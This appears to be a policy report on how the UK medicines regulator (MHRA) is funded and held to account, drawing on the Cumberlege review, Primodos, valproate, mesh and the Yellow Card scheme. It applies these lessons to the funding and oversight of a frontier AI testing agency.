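The MHRA proposed to raise 180 of its fees, 62% of the total, by 8.93% for 2027. The 8.93% compounds four increases in pay costs: 1.76% for higher employer National Insurance, 0.9% for a larger-than-expected pay award, and an assumed 3% in each of the next two years.

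Another 73 fees would change because they no longer match the cost of the service. The fee for a meeting to advise on medical devices, a service the agency proposed as part of the 2025 changes, would rise from £987 to £2,245. If the new fee reflects the actual cost, the old one covered less than half of it. The agency had not run the service before when it set the first fee, and an AI agency would also have to set its first fees without experience.

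The most significant proposals would raise fees for 25 "higher-value" services by about 27%. The fee for a full national licence application would rise from £124,194 to £157,366. Of that, £135,285 is the present fee plus the 8.93%, and the remaining £22,081 would pay for a more reliable service. The MHRA would guarantee to finish its first assessment of a new active substance within 90 days. If it was late, it would refund the part of the increase linked to performance, which on these figures is £22,081, or 14% of the fee.

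The agency would also sell up to ten priority places a year. For an extra £100,000, a company would have its whole application decided in 180 days instead of 210. Small UK companies developing new products could have their fees waived, up to a total of £2 million a year, which is enough for 12 full-price licence applications. The agency expects to cover this cost through efficiency savings. If it doesn't make those savings, taxpayers or other companies will have to pay.

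The MHRA drew up these plans after research with companies, which cared more about predictable timing than refunds. It argued that smaller firms suffer most from delay, because they spend their investors' money while they wait. It also promised that the faster services would not slow the ordinary ones, and that safety decisions would stay objective and independent.

The main alternative is to make the agency less reliant on industry fees. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the department had modelled such funding, and what it would mean for the agency's independence. Zubir Ahmed, then the minister responsible, replied that "no such modelling has been undertaken".

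### Whether industry money affects decisions

In June 2022 the BMJ published a comparison of six medicines regulators by Maryanne Demasi, an Australian journalist, under the title *From FDA to MHRA*. The share of each regulator's budget that came from industry was:

- 96% in Australia;
- 89% at the European Medicines Agency;
- 86% at the MHRA;
- 85% in Japan;
- 65% at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for its work on human drugs;
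- 50.5% in Canada.

Critics quoted in the article argued that regulators funded by fees come to treat companies as customers. The Australian regulator denied that its funding was a conflict of interest. Defenders of fees usually argue that companies ought to pay for a service they profit from, and that they pay the same whether the regulator approves or refuses their application.

That defence is mostly right about the MHRA's application fees. The agency collects annual charges only on licensed medicines, which gives it a reason to approve them, but £11,627 a year is a very weak incentive to approve a dangerous one. Fees more plausibly influence the agency's priorities. The 2026 consultation proposes creating a "Customer Relationship Service" and using the 27% fee increases to make decisions faster and more predictable for companies. Patients have no comparable way to pay for what they want,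 such as better monitoring of old medicines.

A comparison of six regulators also cannot show that fees change decisions, because the countries differ in too many other ways and the article was a journalist's investigation, not a statistical study. The better evidence comes from the United States and concerns deadlines.

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to finish most reviews by a set date. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data and said the effect disappeared once they had corrected it. Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2012 and again found more safety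 problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues reached a similar result in *JAMA* in 2017. They followed 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, about a third, the FDA later withdrew the drug, added its most serious warning or issued a safety alert. These events were nearly twice as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline.

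Difficult applications take longer, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and a drug that was hard to assess may well turn out to have more side effects. This could explain the link between deadlines and side effects even if deadlines do no harm. A 2021 study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li helped to test this. It found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of the month and before national holidays, and that these drugs also have more adverse effects. Holidays have nothing to do with company fees or how difficult a drug is to assess, which suggests that the problem comes from hurrying to meet a date, whoever pays.

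Faster drug approval also saves lives. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the American fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that unsafe drugs could have caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. The estimate of years saved depends on assumptions about how much patients gain from new drugs, but it is a reason to count the benefits of speed as well as the harm.

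On this evidence, the MHRA's deadlines deserve more attention than the source of its money. The agency already decides many applications close to the limit, and its proposed refunds would add a financial penalty for lateness. The risk is smaller than in the American studies because the guarantee applies to the first assessment, not the final decision. An assessor who is short of time at day 90 can send the company a list of questions instead of approving the application.

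### Many payers or a few

The MHRA depends on fees from the industry it regulates, but not on any one company. A single full licence fee is less than 0.1% of the fee income it expects in 2026–27. A company with 100 standard prescription licences would pay about £291,000 in annual charges, or 0.16% of that income. If such a company threatened to leave the UK, ministers might worry about the supply of medicines, but the agency could still pay its staff.

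A frontier AI testing agency might take a smaller share of its budget from industry than the MHRA does, but that share would come from only about six developers. Each developer, and the officials who tested its models, would know that its payments mattered to the agency.

### What a test might cost

In mid-2026 AISI had £66 million a year. This example assumes that half of this, £33 million, pays for testing particular models, and that Parliament allows the institute to recover it in fees. The other half would still pay for research, which benefits everyone and which no developer has ordered. The example also assumes that six developers submit equal numbers of models. In the last column, one of them has left and the testing costs are unchanged.

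| Models a year | Fee per model | Fee after one developer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £3.3 million | £3.96 million |
| 20 | £1.65 million | £1.98 million |
| 40 | £825,000 | £990,000 |

The MHRA's daily rate for laboratory testing also makes the middle row plausible. Its laboratories charge £5,093 a day for batch testing, so ten testers working for 30 days each at that rate would cost about £1.5 million. AI specialists are paid more and need expensive computing, but AISI may not need ten of them on every model.

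A large developer could afford even the highest of these fees, which would be small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. But the same fee could be a serious barrier for a university or a new company. A waiver for small firms, like the one the MHRA plans, would be a reasonable answer, though someone else would have to cover the cost.

Losing a developer would be a bigger problem for the agency than the size of the fee. Each of the six developers would pay £5.5 million a year, a sixth of the fee income. If one left, the agency would lose that sum at once but would still have to employ the same people, because it needs a specialist in biological weapons however many models it tests. Under rules like the MHRA's, it could not raise the other developers' fees until new regulations came into force.

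Developers would not submit equal numbers of models. Anthropic alone released four between June and September 2026. If one company submitted eight of 20 models and then left, the agency would lose £13.2 million, a fifth of its whole budget. To recover £33 million from the remaining 12 models, it would have to charge £2.75 million for each, two-thirds more than before, which would give the remaining companies a stronger reason to leave.

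A company could benefit from this without leaving. While testers were deciding how to report a bad result, it could mention in a meeting that it was reviewing its presence in Britain. An honest official might resist the pressure, but the agency's finance director would have to plan for the company's possible departure.

A sudden rise in the number of models would instead leave the agency short of testers. If it had planned for 20 models and received 40, it would collect twice the expected fees but have the same staff. Recruiting more testers might take a year, and by then the number of models could have fallen. The agency would need to save the surplus in the meantime, which a trading fund could do more easily than an executive agency like the present MHRA.

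### Fee, levy or general taxation

A fee per test puts the cost of testing on the company whose model is tested. If testing remained voluntary, though, a fee would give developers another reason not to submit their models, so it makes sense only after an Act has made the test compulsory.

The fee would also influence how companies describe their products. The MHRA charges £1,593 for an ordinary major variation to a national licence, just over 1% of the price of a new one, because assessors only have to look at what has changed. But when an AI model is trained further, testers may have to repeat most of the tests. If updates were cheap, developers would call new models updates, and the agency would test them at a loss. Charging by the day of testing would remove most of the incentive to do this.

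A **levy on turnover** would charge each developer according to its UK sales, whether or not it had released anything that year. The MHRA's annual licence charges are a partial precedent, since they can depend on the value of the medicine a company sells. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a closer precedent because it can fund its online safety work by charging large online platforms according to their worldwide revenue.

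If the six developers had combined UK sales of £2 billion, for example, a levy of 1.65% would raise the £33 million. The money could pay for investigating incidents and for testing models that have no sales because the developer gives the weights away. Deciding to run another test would not change the agency's income.

The hard part of a levy would be deciding which sales to count. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and it builds its models into products that people use for free. A levy on all its UK turnover would make Google pay for most of the agency, so the agency would depend on one company more than it would under a fee. If the levy covered only sales of AI models, every company would have to separate those sales from the rest of its business, and each would have reason to report as little as possible. A levy would also need Parliament's approval because it is a form of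 tax.

**General taxation** has none of these problems. The testers' pay would not depend on whether a developer stayed in Britain, and the agency could examine any model it could obtain. Tax funding can also be defended on principle, because a drug company pays the MHRA and gets permission to sell, but at present a developer gets no permission from AISI, and a test for biological weapons mainly benefits the public.

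The weakness is that ministers decide the budget. They could cut it in a spending review, or after a complaint from Washington, and the agency would have no fee income to replace the lost money. The health department's cut to the MHRA's budget shows that fees do not fully protect an agency from cuts.

On the figures above, taxation is the better way to fund the agency while testing is voluntary, because the sum is small for a government, whereas six companies would each pay a large share of it. If Parliament makes testing compulsory, the agency could charge developers for the days testers spend on each model and keep public money for research and specialist staff. The Treasury should then agree in advance to replace the lost fees when a developer leaves. Otherwise, the agency would have to choose between cutting testers and keeping its largest payers happy.

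## What the Cumberlege review found about the regulator

The Cumberlege review examined how long British regulators took to act on signs that a product already on the market was hurting people. Its formal name is the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety (IMMDS) Review. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, announced it in the Commons on 21 February 2018, after patients had campaigned for years, and for decades in two of the three cases it covered. He appointed Baroness Julia Cumberlege, a Conservative peer and former health minister, to chair it.

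Cumberlege worked with Sir Cyril Chantler, a paediatrician, and Simon Whale, who handled communications. Over two years the three of them met more than 700 people across the UK, mostly women. They questioned regulators, companies and doctors' organisations at oral hearings, and read old files in the National Archives and in a Berlin archive. They published the IMMDS Review's *First Do No Harm* (2020) on 8 July, with nine recommendations:

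1. The government should apologise to the affected families.
2. A Patient Safety Commissioner, independent of the health system and accountable to Parliament, should speak for patients.
3. A new Redress Agency should settle claims over medicines and devices without a court case.
4. Separate schemes should help people harmed in the three cases with the costs of care.
5. Networks of specialist centres should treat women with mesh injuries and families affected by medicines taken in pregnancy.
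6. The MHRA needs "substantial revision".
7. A central database should record every device that surgeons implant, and in whom.
8. Doctors should declare their interests on a public register, and companies should have to disclose what they pay doctors and hospitals.
9. A task force should carry out the recommendations.

Recommendation 6 is the review's only recommendation that names the MHRA. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, had asked the panel to judge how the health system in England responded to reports of harm, and the panel did not try to settle whether each product had caused the harm. That was already clear for two of the products, but scientists still disagreed about the oldest, the hormone pregnancy test Primodos.

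### Hormone pregnancy tests

A hormone pregnancy test was a dose of synthetic sex hormones, often two tablets. It caused bleeding a few days later in women who were not pregnant, so a woman who did not bleed could assume she was pregnant. British doctors used the tests from the 1950s until 1978. The leading brand was Primodos, made by the German company Schering.

In 1967 Isabel Gal and colleagues compared 100 mothers of babies with spina bifida or hydrocephalus with 100 mothers of healthy babies. Significantly more mothers of affected babies had taken a hormone pregnancy test. The Committee on Safety of Drugs saw the paper before publication. The government had set up the committee in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, but the committee had no legal powers and relied on companies to follow its advice. Its members thought the comparison was flawed, partly because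 the families of affected babies came from all over southern England and those of healthy babies from a single hospital in Surrey. They added the tests to a larger study of their own, which produced results in stages.

| Date | What the committee knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Gal's results | Told the press that it saw no need for a general warning |
| June 1970 | Mothers of 8 of 87 affected babies had taken hormones, against 2 in the comparison group | Nothing |
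| May 1973 | More use of the tests by mothers of babies with cleft palate and other abnormalities | Nothing |
| November 1974 | Mothers of 23 of 136 affected babies had taken a test, against 9 of 149 others | Decided not to approach the manufacturers yet |
| June 1975 | Early results now in print, and action by regulators abroad | Wrote to all doctors advising against the tests |
| November 1977 | Final results, and evidence that doctors were still using the tests | Wrote to doctors and pharmacists again |

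In the 1974 figures, the rate was 17% among affected babies and 6% among the others. By then the committee had become the Committee on Safety of Medicines and could take a product off the market. Its members held back because they wanted to finish the study within six months and worried that the results would leak. Bill Inman, the doctor in charge of its work on side effects, told Schering about them anyway in January 1975.

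Officials also lost track of each other's decisions. In 1970 another committee, which advised doctors on NHS prescribing, got Schering to drop pregnancy testing from the listed uses of Primodos. Nobody wrote to tell doctors. The health department later licensed several rival products with pregnancy testing still among their uses, on applications made in 1972. The Medicines Act gave automatic licences to products already on sale, whether or not anyone had shown they were safe. In the year to June 1977, pharmacists still dispensed about 55,000 prescriptions for Primodos, and Schering estimated that 9.3%, or roughly 5,100, were for pregnancy tests. The committee learned this in October 1977, when someone telephoned the company to ask. The panel found no sign in the archives that any regulator had asked before (p. 82).

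The panel concluded that doctors should have stopped using the tests for pregnancy in 1967, and that the committee missed further chances in 1970, 1973 and 1974 (pp. 73, 80). The panel accepted that the scientific link was tenuous in 1967. But the committee had focused on whether the evidence justified a warning, even though the tests were unnecessary. Laboratories could test a urine sample without any risk to the baby, and in 1967 the department asked hospitals to accept samples from GPs. Inman himself wrote to Gal that he did not think the tests useful enough "to justify even the slightest risk of teratogenicity", meaning damage to the developing baby.

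Others urged more caution at the time. In 1964 R. W. Smithells, an expert whose work the committee had read, argued that doctors must stop using a drug in early pregnancy if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it was harmful. Schering's British subsidiary was also more cautious than the regulator. In 1968 it told the German parent company that the burden of proof lay with the manufacturer, and a year later it recommended dropping the pregnancy use.

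Researchers disagree about whether the hormone pregnancy tests caused malformations. In 2017 an expert group set up by the Commission on Human Medicines concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link but could not rule one out. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor, pooled the published studies in 2018 and found an increased risk. A second British expert group and the European Medicines Agency both rejected his analysis, mainly because the studies behind it were weak. The panel's criticism holds either way, because women lost almost nothing by having a laboratory test instead, so a credible suspicion was reason enough to stop using the hormone tests.

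The MHRA did not exist while hormone pregnancy tests were on sale, but its staff acted as secretariat to the 2017 group. Marie Lyon, who chairs the Association for Children Damaged by Hormone Pregnancy Tests, attended as an observer. She told the panel that the group's chair had publicly rebuked her for trying to question a statement from the MHRA. The minutes record the chair's assurance that she would invite Lyon to contribute. Families who came to give evidence got only a short hearing, and the MHRA later apologised for their distress. The panel suggested that future groups have an independent secretariat, but it did not think the procedural faults had changed the group's conclusions (pp. 89, 95).

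### Sodium valproate

Valproate is a very effective treatment for epilepsy, and for some patients nothing else works. About 27,000 women of childbearing age were taking it in the UK when the panel reported. According to research the panel cited, around 10% of children whose mothers take it in pregnancy have physical defects such as spina bifida, and around 40% have developmental delay or autism (p. 6).

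The regulator knew of a danger when it licensed valproate in 1972. The data sheet for doctors recorded harm to animal foetuses and reserved the drug for severe epilepsy that had resisted other treatment. Evidence of harm to children emerged in the early 1980s, and researchers described a "foetal valproate syndrome" in 1984. The data sheet first mentioned neural tube defects in 1990, developmental delay in 2003 and lower verbal IQ in 2005.

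Unlike Primodos, valproate had benefits that justified keeping it on sale. A pregnant woman who stops taking it may have seizures that endanger her and the baby. Doctors were advised that the risks of epilepsy drugs did not justify discouraging women who needed them from having children. The stronger complaint is that many women never got to weigh the risk themselves. Some told the panel that nobody had warned them. Others said doctors had told them the risk was low and scans would pick up any problem. Doctors also prescribed valproate as a first choice, although the guidance reserved it for patients for whom other drugs had failed (p. 39).

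Developmental delay was the most common harm and the hardest to detect, because it may not show until a child starts school. The only British register of epilepsy drugs in pregnancy began in the mid-1990s and was voluntary. It covered at most 30% of pregnancies among women with epilepsy, and followed them for only three months after the birth (p. 48). A European review eventually led to a Pregnancy Prevention Programme, which requires doctors to make sure women understand the danger. In 2020 the panel found that babies were still being born with disabilities to mothers who had not known the risk (p. 46).

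### Pelvic mesh

Surgeons implanted polypropylene mesh to treat stress incontinence and to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place. It helped many women, but others suffered chronic pain, infection or nerve damage. Some could no longer have sex, and some came to rely on crutches or a wheelchair.

The panel could not say how many women had received mesh, or what proportion of them had been harmed by it (p. 5). In 2003 NICE recommended that surgeons record results for the most common kind of incontinence tape for at least ten years, preferably in a national registry. This never happened, and no organisation was responsible for checking that hospitals followed NICE's guidance (pp. 40, 44). In April 2018 NHS statisticians published an audit of hospital records from 2008 to 2017. Critics attacked the audit for leaving out private hospitals and understating long-term complications.

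The MHRA knew even less, because it took no part in assessing devices before they went on sale and kept a list only of those in the lowest risk class. It might not learn that a particular implant was in use in Britain until somebody reported a problem (p. 51). Women who reported problems often had to identify the product themselves, from paperwork they had kept after their operations.

The NHS restricted mesh surgery in July 2018, after the panel urged it to. Capsticks' *First Do No Harm* (2020), a law firm's briefing, describes the restriction as a "high vigilance" pause. The panel did not later call for a permanent ban. It also questioned how a regulator in one country could consider a mesh safe when a regulator in another did not, and asked the MHRA to explain in detail any decision that differed from those of other major regulators (p. 51).

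### The panel's criticisms of the MHRA

In the report's best-known line, from her covering letter, Cumberlege called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive" (p. ii). She meant the NHS, private hospitals, professional bodies, manufacturers and policymakers as well as the regulators. Much of the report's criticism is of doctors who told women that their pain was in their heads or who operated without proper consent, and the MHRA is not responsible for either.

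The panel was more measured about the agency itself and wrote mostly about what should change. In Recommendation 6, it calls for revision "particularly in relation to adverse event reporting and medical device regulation" (p. 14). It gives its reasons across several chapters.

The panel wanted the law to set deadlines for the MHRA to decide how to respond to a safety problem. The agency would have to publish how often it met these deadlines and report any it missed to the Patient Safety Commissioner (p. 50).

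The panel found "gross under-reporting" of harm through the Yellow Card scheme, which patients and clinicians use to report suspected side effects (p. 7). It wrote that even health professionals did not use the scheme routinely. By the time of the review, patients sent in more reports than any other group, but some women found they could not update theirs when their symptoms changed (pp. 52–53).

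The review proposed that manufacturers apply to the MHRA before selling a medical device, and that the agency keep a register from which it could remove products. This would have made device regulation more like the agency's licensing of medicines (pp. 14, 51).

The panel wrote that the agency "must work both for patients and with them" (p. 13). It asked that the agency be legally required to show how patients' views had influenced each decision, and that it publish reasons ordinary people could understand.

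The panel was also uneasy about the agency's ties to industry. Sling the Mesh, a campaign group, told it that the MHRA had been too close to the companies it regulates, through shared aims, frequent contact and staff who moved between them. The MHRA's written evidence showed that 12 people in its devices division, about 11% of the staff, had worked in industry, and that seven of them were in senior grades. The agency replied that it needed their expertise and managed the risk by barring staff from owning shares in the industry and keeping new recruits off their former employer's products for at least two years. The panel accepted the need for expertise but thought the arrangement still left the agency open to "both perceived and actual influences from industry" (p. 36).

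The MHRA was more open to criticism over the outside experts who advise it. It told the panel that it relied on them to declare their own conflicts of interest and acted if something came to light. Lyon had raised concerns about the past consultancy of one expert on the 2017 group, and the expert took no further part. The panel concluded that self-declaration had not been enough, and that organisations should consider doing their own checks before appointing anyone (p. 37).

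Industry funding is a poor explanation for what happened with mesh. The MHRA knew less about devices such as mesh than about medicines, yet companies paid for most of its work on medicines, while the health department paid for 95% of its work on devices (p. 36).

### Replies from the MHRA, ministers and patients

In some of its answers to the panel, the MHRA in effect blamed legal constraints. It said it had wanted to publish reports of faulty devices, but other European countries would not agree to include this in the new EU rules (p. 53). The panel partly accepted this defence, acknowledging that European law was the reason there was no full device list. The agency conceded more on the handling of patients and conflicts of interest. It agreed that it needed to review its policies and promised to change how it dealt with families.

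The government accepted Recommendation 6 in July 2021, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Government response to the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices* (2021). The government pointed to the MHRA's delivery plan for 2021–23, "Putting patients first".

Kath Sansom, the founder of Sling the Mesh, welcomed the report, which she said recognised "the total failure in patient safety, regulation and oversight in the UK" (quoted in Medical Brief, a news digest). Others doubted that much would follow. The health department paid an outside company to run the Patient Reference Group, a panel of 14 patients, carers and relatives that met seven times in 2021 to examine the government's plans. In its report, the panel complained that officials' talk of an "overhaul" of Yellow Card reporting sounded like public relations, and asked for reporting of harm to be compulsory (Patient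 Reference Group, 2021). Lyon, its co-chair, wrote that the "culture of protect and deny" continued at the department and the MHRA, and that ministers were assessing their own work.

### How far agency status was to blame

The panel sought independence through a commissioner who would report to a committee of MPs and could criticise the regulator from outside. It did not want to replace the MHRA, and it thought another regulator unnecessary in "an already crowded field" (p. 10). It also did not propose taking the MHRA out of the health department, though Lyon's criticism could be read as an argument for doing so.

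The history gives only limited support to the idea that agency status caused the failures. The government did not begin creating executive agencies until 1988, a decade after the last hormone pregnancy tests left the market. In the 1970s, officials in an ordinary part of the health department licensed medicines on the advice of an expert committee, and they were even closer to ministers than the MHRA is. The archives the panel quotes show an underfunded study, experts who wanted better proof, and a fear that bad publicity would frighten women off the contraceptive pill, which contains similar hormones. They do not show any minister holding up a warning. Inman later blamed the delay on other urgent work and a lack of staff and equipment (p. 80).

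Being part of a department may have helped in one respect. At a meeting in May 1975, the committee's chairman worried that the law might oblige it to warn doctors of any link it knew about, and the department's lawyer agreed that this could cause difficulty. The committee issued its warning two weeks later. Newspapers and television were also asking questions, so the legal worry was probably not the only reason for the warning.

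American regulators acted on hormone pregnancy tests before British ones did, even though the Food and Drug Administration is part of a government department. France's medicines regulator has been a separate legal entity since the 1990s, yet valproate harmed so many French children that the state set up a compensation scheme. These two examples count against structure as the main explanation, though they cannot show that it makes no difference.

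The mesh case also suggests that independence alone would not have prevented the harm. A fully independent MHRA with the same powers would still have had no say over which devices went on sale and no list of the riskier ones. Much of the harm also arose in the NHS, where surgeons did not explain the risks, GPs did not recognise complications, and managers did not collect results.

A better case against the department is that when someone accuses the regulator of a mistake, the minister who answers for it in Parliament has a reason to defend its record and depends on it for the facts. In 1978 Gal sent the minister, Roland Moyle, a report that accused the committee of acting too slowly, and the officials who drafted his reply took their arguments from the committee itself (p. 84). That May, Moyle had told MPs that he might have accepted a link between the tests and birth defects until that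 day, when he received reassuring early figures from Germany.

The same problem came back in 2014, when a health minister asked the MHRA to review the historical evidence on Primodos. The agency looked at 36 published studies and found too little to show that the tests had caused birth defects. That was a defensible reading of weak evidence, but campaigners had little reason to trust it, because the MHRA had inherited the committee's work.

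Because the MHRA and the health department are one legal person, anyone who wants to sue over the regulator's conduct has to sue the health secretary. In 2019, solicitors for the Primodos families wrote to the health secretary and to the companies that had taken over Schering and Roussel, which had both made hormone pregnancy tests. An admission of fault by the MHRA could therefore cost the department money, and the department sets the MHRA's objectives. A legally separate regulator would also worry about being sued, but its sponsoring department would risk less money by letting it admit a mistake.

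### What an AI testing body could learn

AISI is in much the same position as the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1967. It studies products under voluntary agreements with their makers, who decide what to do about its findings. The panel called this arrangement a "clear and obvious flaw" in the early drug safety system, because the manufacturers had a financial interest in keeping their products on sale (p. 75). Parliament corrected the flaw with the 1968 Act, but after its new powers came into force, the committee still took nearly four years to issue a warning. Legal powers would help AISI, but it would also have to be willing to use them on incomplete evidence.

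The pressure to defend a department's record could be stronger for AISI than it was for the medicines committee. Under changes it set out in July 2026, the Cabinet Office took over the institute from DSIT, along with AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector. If testers found a serious fault in a model that civil servants already used, they would embarrass their own minister. Agency status would not remove that conflict. An outside reviewer who reported to MPs, similar to the Patient Safety Commissioner, could ask how long the institute had known about the fault and what it had done. A reviewer would cost far less than a new regulator, and ministers could appoint one before Parliament gave anyone the power to block a model.

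Approving a model brings a different difficulty. Once an agency has licensed a product, any later warning about it will lead people to ask why the agency let it onto the market. AISI does not certify models as safe, so it can report a danger without contradicting itself. An agency that licensed Alder, the imaginary model in the licensing example, would lose that freedom. But a regulator's public statements can constrain it too. In 1967 the medicines committee had approved nothing and had only told the press that a general warning was unnecessary, yet eight years later Inman privately admitted that "we are defenceless" over the delay. AISI could end up in a similar position if it publicly described a model's safeguards as strong.

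An agency can reduce this risk by assigning reports of danger to staff who did not work on the original approval. It can also decide in advance how much evidence it needs before it acts, requiring less when users would lose less. Valproate was worth keeping despite its risks because some patients had no alternative, whereas nobody needed Primodos. For many customers, a new frontier model is closer to Primodos, because the previous version still does most of the same jobs. If testers had good reason to think that Alder's new version helped people make weapons, the agency could order the company to go back to the old one while it investigated. The argument for doing so would be weaker for a hospital or bank that had built its systems around the new version.

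Missing data did the most damage in the mesh and valproate cases, and neither independence nor the power to approve products would have supplied that data. An AI agency would have one advantage over the MHRA, because developers that host their own models have records of how those models are used, whereas nobody could count the women with mesh. But the agency would need a legal right to see those records. Nobody routinely records which model a fraudster used, so the police might never connect a hundred similar crimes. If long use of a chatbot affected how children learn, teachers and parents might take years to notice, as they did with the effects of valproate. The valproate register depended on volunteers and missed at least 70% of the pregnancies it was meant to follow. A voluntary scheme for reporting AI incidents could easily miss as large a share.

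## How harm is detected after approval, and what has been reformed

Trials miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear, so the MHRA needs people to report when a medicine or device seems to have hurt someone. They use the Yellow Card scheme, which the Committee on Safety of Drugs started in 1964 with a yellow form for doctors to post. People can now report on a website or an app.

### Who reports, and who has to

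Anyone can send a Yellow Card report, about themselves or on behalf of someone else, according to the MHRA's *#MedSafetyWeek (3-9 November 2025)* (2025). The scheme covers medicines, vaccines, blood products and devices, as well as fake products and e-cigarettes. One large exception is that NHS staff in Scotland report device problems to a separate Scottish system, according to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*.

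Patients and clinicians report suspected reactions voluntarily. The agency asks clinicians to report every serious one. For new medicines, which have a black triangle on the leaflet, it asks for minor reactions too. Nobody has to prove that the product was the cause.

A company that holds a licence must report any serious suspected reaction to the MHRA within 15 days of learning about it, and any other suspected reaction within 90 days.

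### How a report becomes a signal

MHRA staff enter each report in a database and search it continually for signals, or possible harms that nobody had recognised before. According to the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*, a signal can also be a known side effect that becomes more frequent. Many reports turn out to be coincidences, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons.

Assessors use statistics to pick out combinations worth a closer look. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

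PRR = (*a* ÷ *A*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *C*)

Here *A* is the number of reports about one medicine, and *a* is the number of those that mention a particular reaction. *C* and *c* are the same counts for all other medicines. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a new heart tablet (2%) mention liver failure, compared with 2,500 of 500,000 reports about other medicines (0.5%). The ratio is then 4.

In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues tested this method on Yellow Card data. They proposed treating a combination as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test suggesting chance was an unlikely explanation. The MHRA now uses a more elaborate version that gives less weight to ratios based on very few reports.

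The ratio works even if nobody knows how many people take the tablet, but it can mislead. A newspaper story about liver failure would prompt more reports of it, and the ratio would rise even though the tablet was no more dangerous.

A few reports may be enough to link a very rare condition to a medicine. The MHRA describes one such case in *‘The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated’*, an article published by England's Patient Safety Commissioner. A small number of reports linked a medicine to calciphylaxis, in which calcium blocks small blood vessels and the skin dies.

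Assessors then look for better evidence, such as GP records, company studies and reports from other countries, because Yellow Cards are often incomplete and rarely rule out other causes. The MHRA listed both weaknesses in a presentation it released under freedom of information law.

The system worked quickly on the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine. By 31 March 2021, after 20.2 million doses, the MHRA had received 79 reports of an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets, and 19 of those patients had died. That is about four cases per million doses, far too rare for a trial to find. On 7 April, three months after doctors began using the vaccine, the agency announced that the link between the vaccine and the clots looked increasingly strong, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended a different vaccine for healthy people under 30.

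### What the agency can do about it

The agency's mildest response is to add a warning to the leaflet and tell doctors. It can also restrict who may take a medicine. Since January 2024, doctors have not been able to start anyone under 55 on valproate unless two specialists agree that no other treatment would work or be tolerable.

As a last resort, the MHRA can withdraw a medicine. In March 2023 it withdrew cough medicines containing pholcodine because people who had taken them were more likely to have a severe allergic reaction to the muscle relaxants used in anaesthesia. European regulators had reviewed this suspected risk in 2011, but found the evidence too weak and asked for a study, whose results came out in 2022. Regulators can therefore take more than a decade to act on a signal, even when they notice it promptly.

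### How much goes unreported

Before the pandemic, the agency received around 40,000 reports of suspected reactions a year. In 2021 it received about 425,000 on Covid-19 vaccines alone. In 2024–25 it assessed more than 101,000 reports, but the increase from the pre-pandemic level is hard to interpret because the agency's published counts do not all cover the same reports. Some, such as those in the MHRA's *FOI 2024/00080* (2024), leave out reports that arrive through companies.

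Use of the scheme also varies across the UK. Patients and the public sent 35% of the reports that Yellow Card Centre Northern Ireland received in 2024–25, after the number they sent rose by 18%. Yellow Card Centre Wales counted 3,757 reports that year, 6% more than the year before.

These reports cover only a small fraction of the reactions that occur. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. If that rate applied to Britain now, 101,000 reports would represent about 1.7 million reactions. This estimate is rough because the studies are old and their results varied widely, but the true total is almost certainly many times the reported one.

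The scheme can therefore reveal a new harm, as it did with the vaccine, but it can't show how common the harm is. The agency can measure that only if it knows how many people used the product and what happened to them, the information it lacked about mesh.

### What ministers accepted in 2021

On 21 July 2021 the government published its full response to the Cumberlege review. It accepted four of the nine recommendations in full: an apology, a Patient Safety Commissioner, reform of the MHRA and a database of implants. It agreed in principle that doctors should declare their interests, but wanted their employers to publish the declarations.

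It accepted two more in part. It had opened eight specialist mesh centres, but it would not create a new network for children affected by medicines in pregnancy. It also declined to set up an independent task force and pointed to its Patient Reference Group instead.

Ministers rejected the other two recommendations, for a Redress Agency and for separate schemes to pay for the care of people harmed in the three cases. They wrote that their priority was to make medicines and devices safer. That does not answer the panel's point, because making future products safer does not help people already injured.

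The MHRA promised to involve patients more, and published a strategy for doing so in October 2021. It set up a pilot group of 15 patients to advise on new medicines, and promised to include patient representatives in the work of the Commission on Human Medicines. But it refused to give its expert groups an independent secretariat, which the panel had suggested after the dispute over Primodos. These steps give patients more chances to speak, but they are weak evidence that the agency's culture has changed. A change in culture would show in how the agency treats the next group of patients who say a product has harmed them.

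### Reporting systems and device rules

The government also promised SafetyConnect, a single system for reports on medicines, devices and blood products. It was due to be fully in place by March 2022, with data open to patients. The MHRA says that during the pandemic it moved Yellow Card reporting onto a digital platform and used AI to manage the volume. But in October 2025 the agency still had difficulty getting enough data for safety monitoring, and Zubir Ahmed offered to help. The panel had wanted legal deadlines for responding to safety problems. Published results against those deadlines would have let outsiders judge whether the agency now acts sooner.

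New device rules took much longer. The government aimed to have a complete new regime by April 2022, but the first major part, on post-market surveillance, took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must now:

- plan how they will collect evidence about a device throughout its life;
- report serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health;
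- tell the MHRA if known, less serious problems become significantly more frequent or severe;
- review the evidence on higher-risk devices at regular intervals.

These duties would have helped with mesh only up to a point, because a manufacturer can't report what it doesn't know about. If a surgeon told a woman that her pain had nothing to do with her implant, and she did not complain to anyone else, the company would have had nothing to report.

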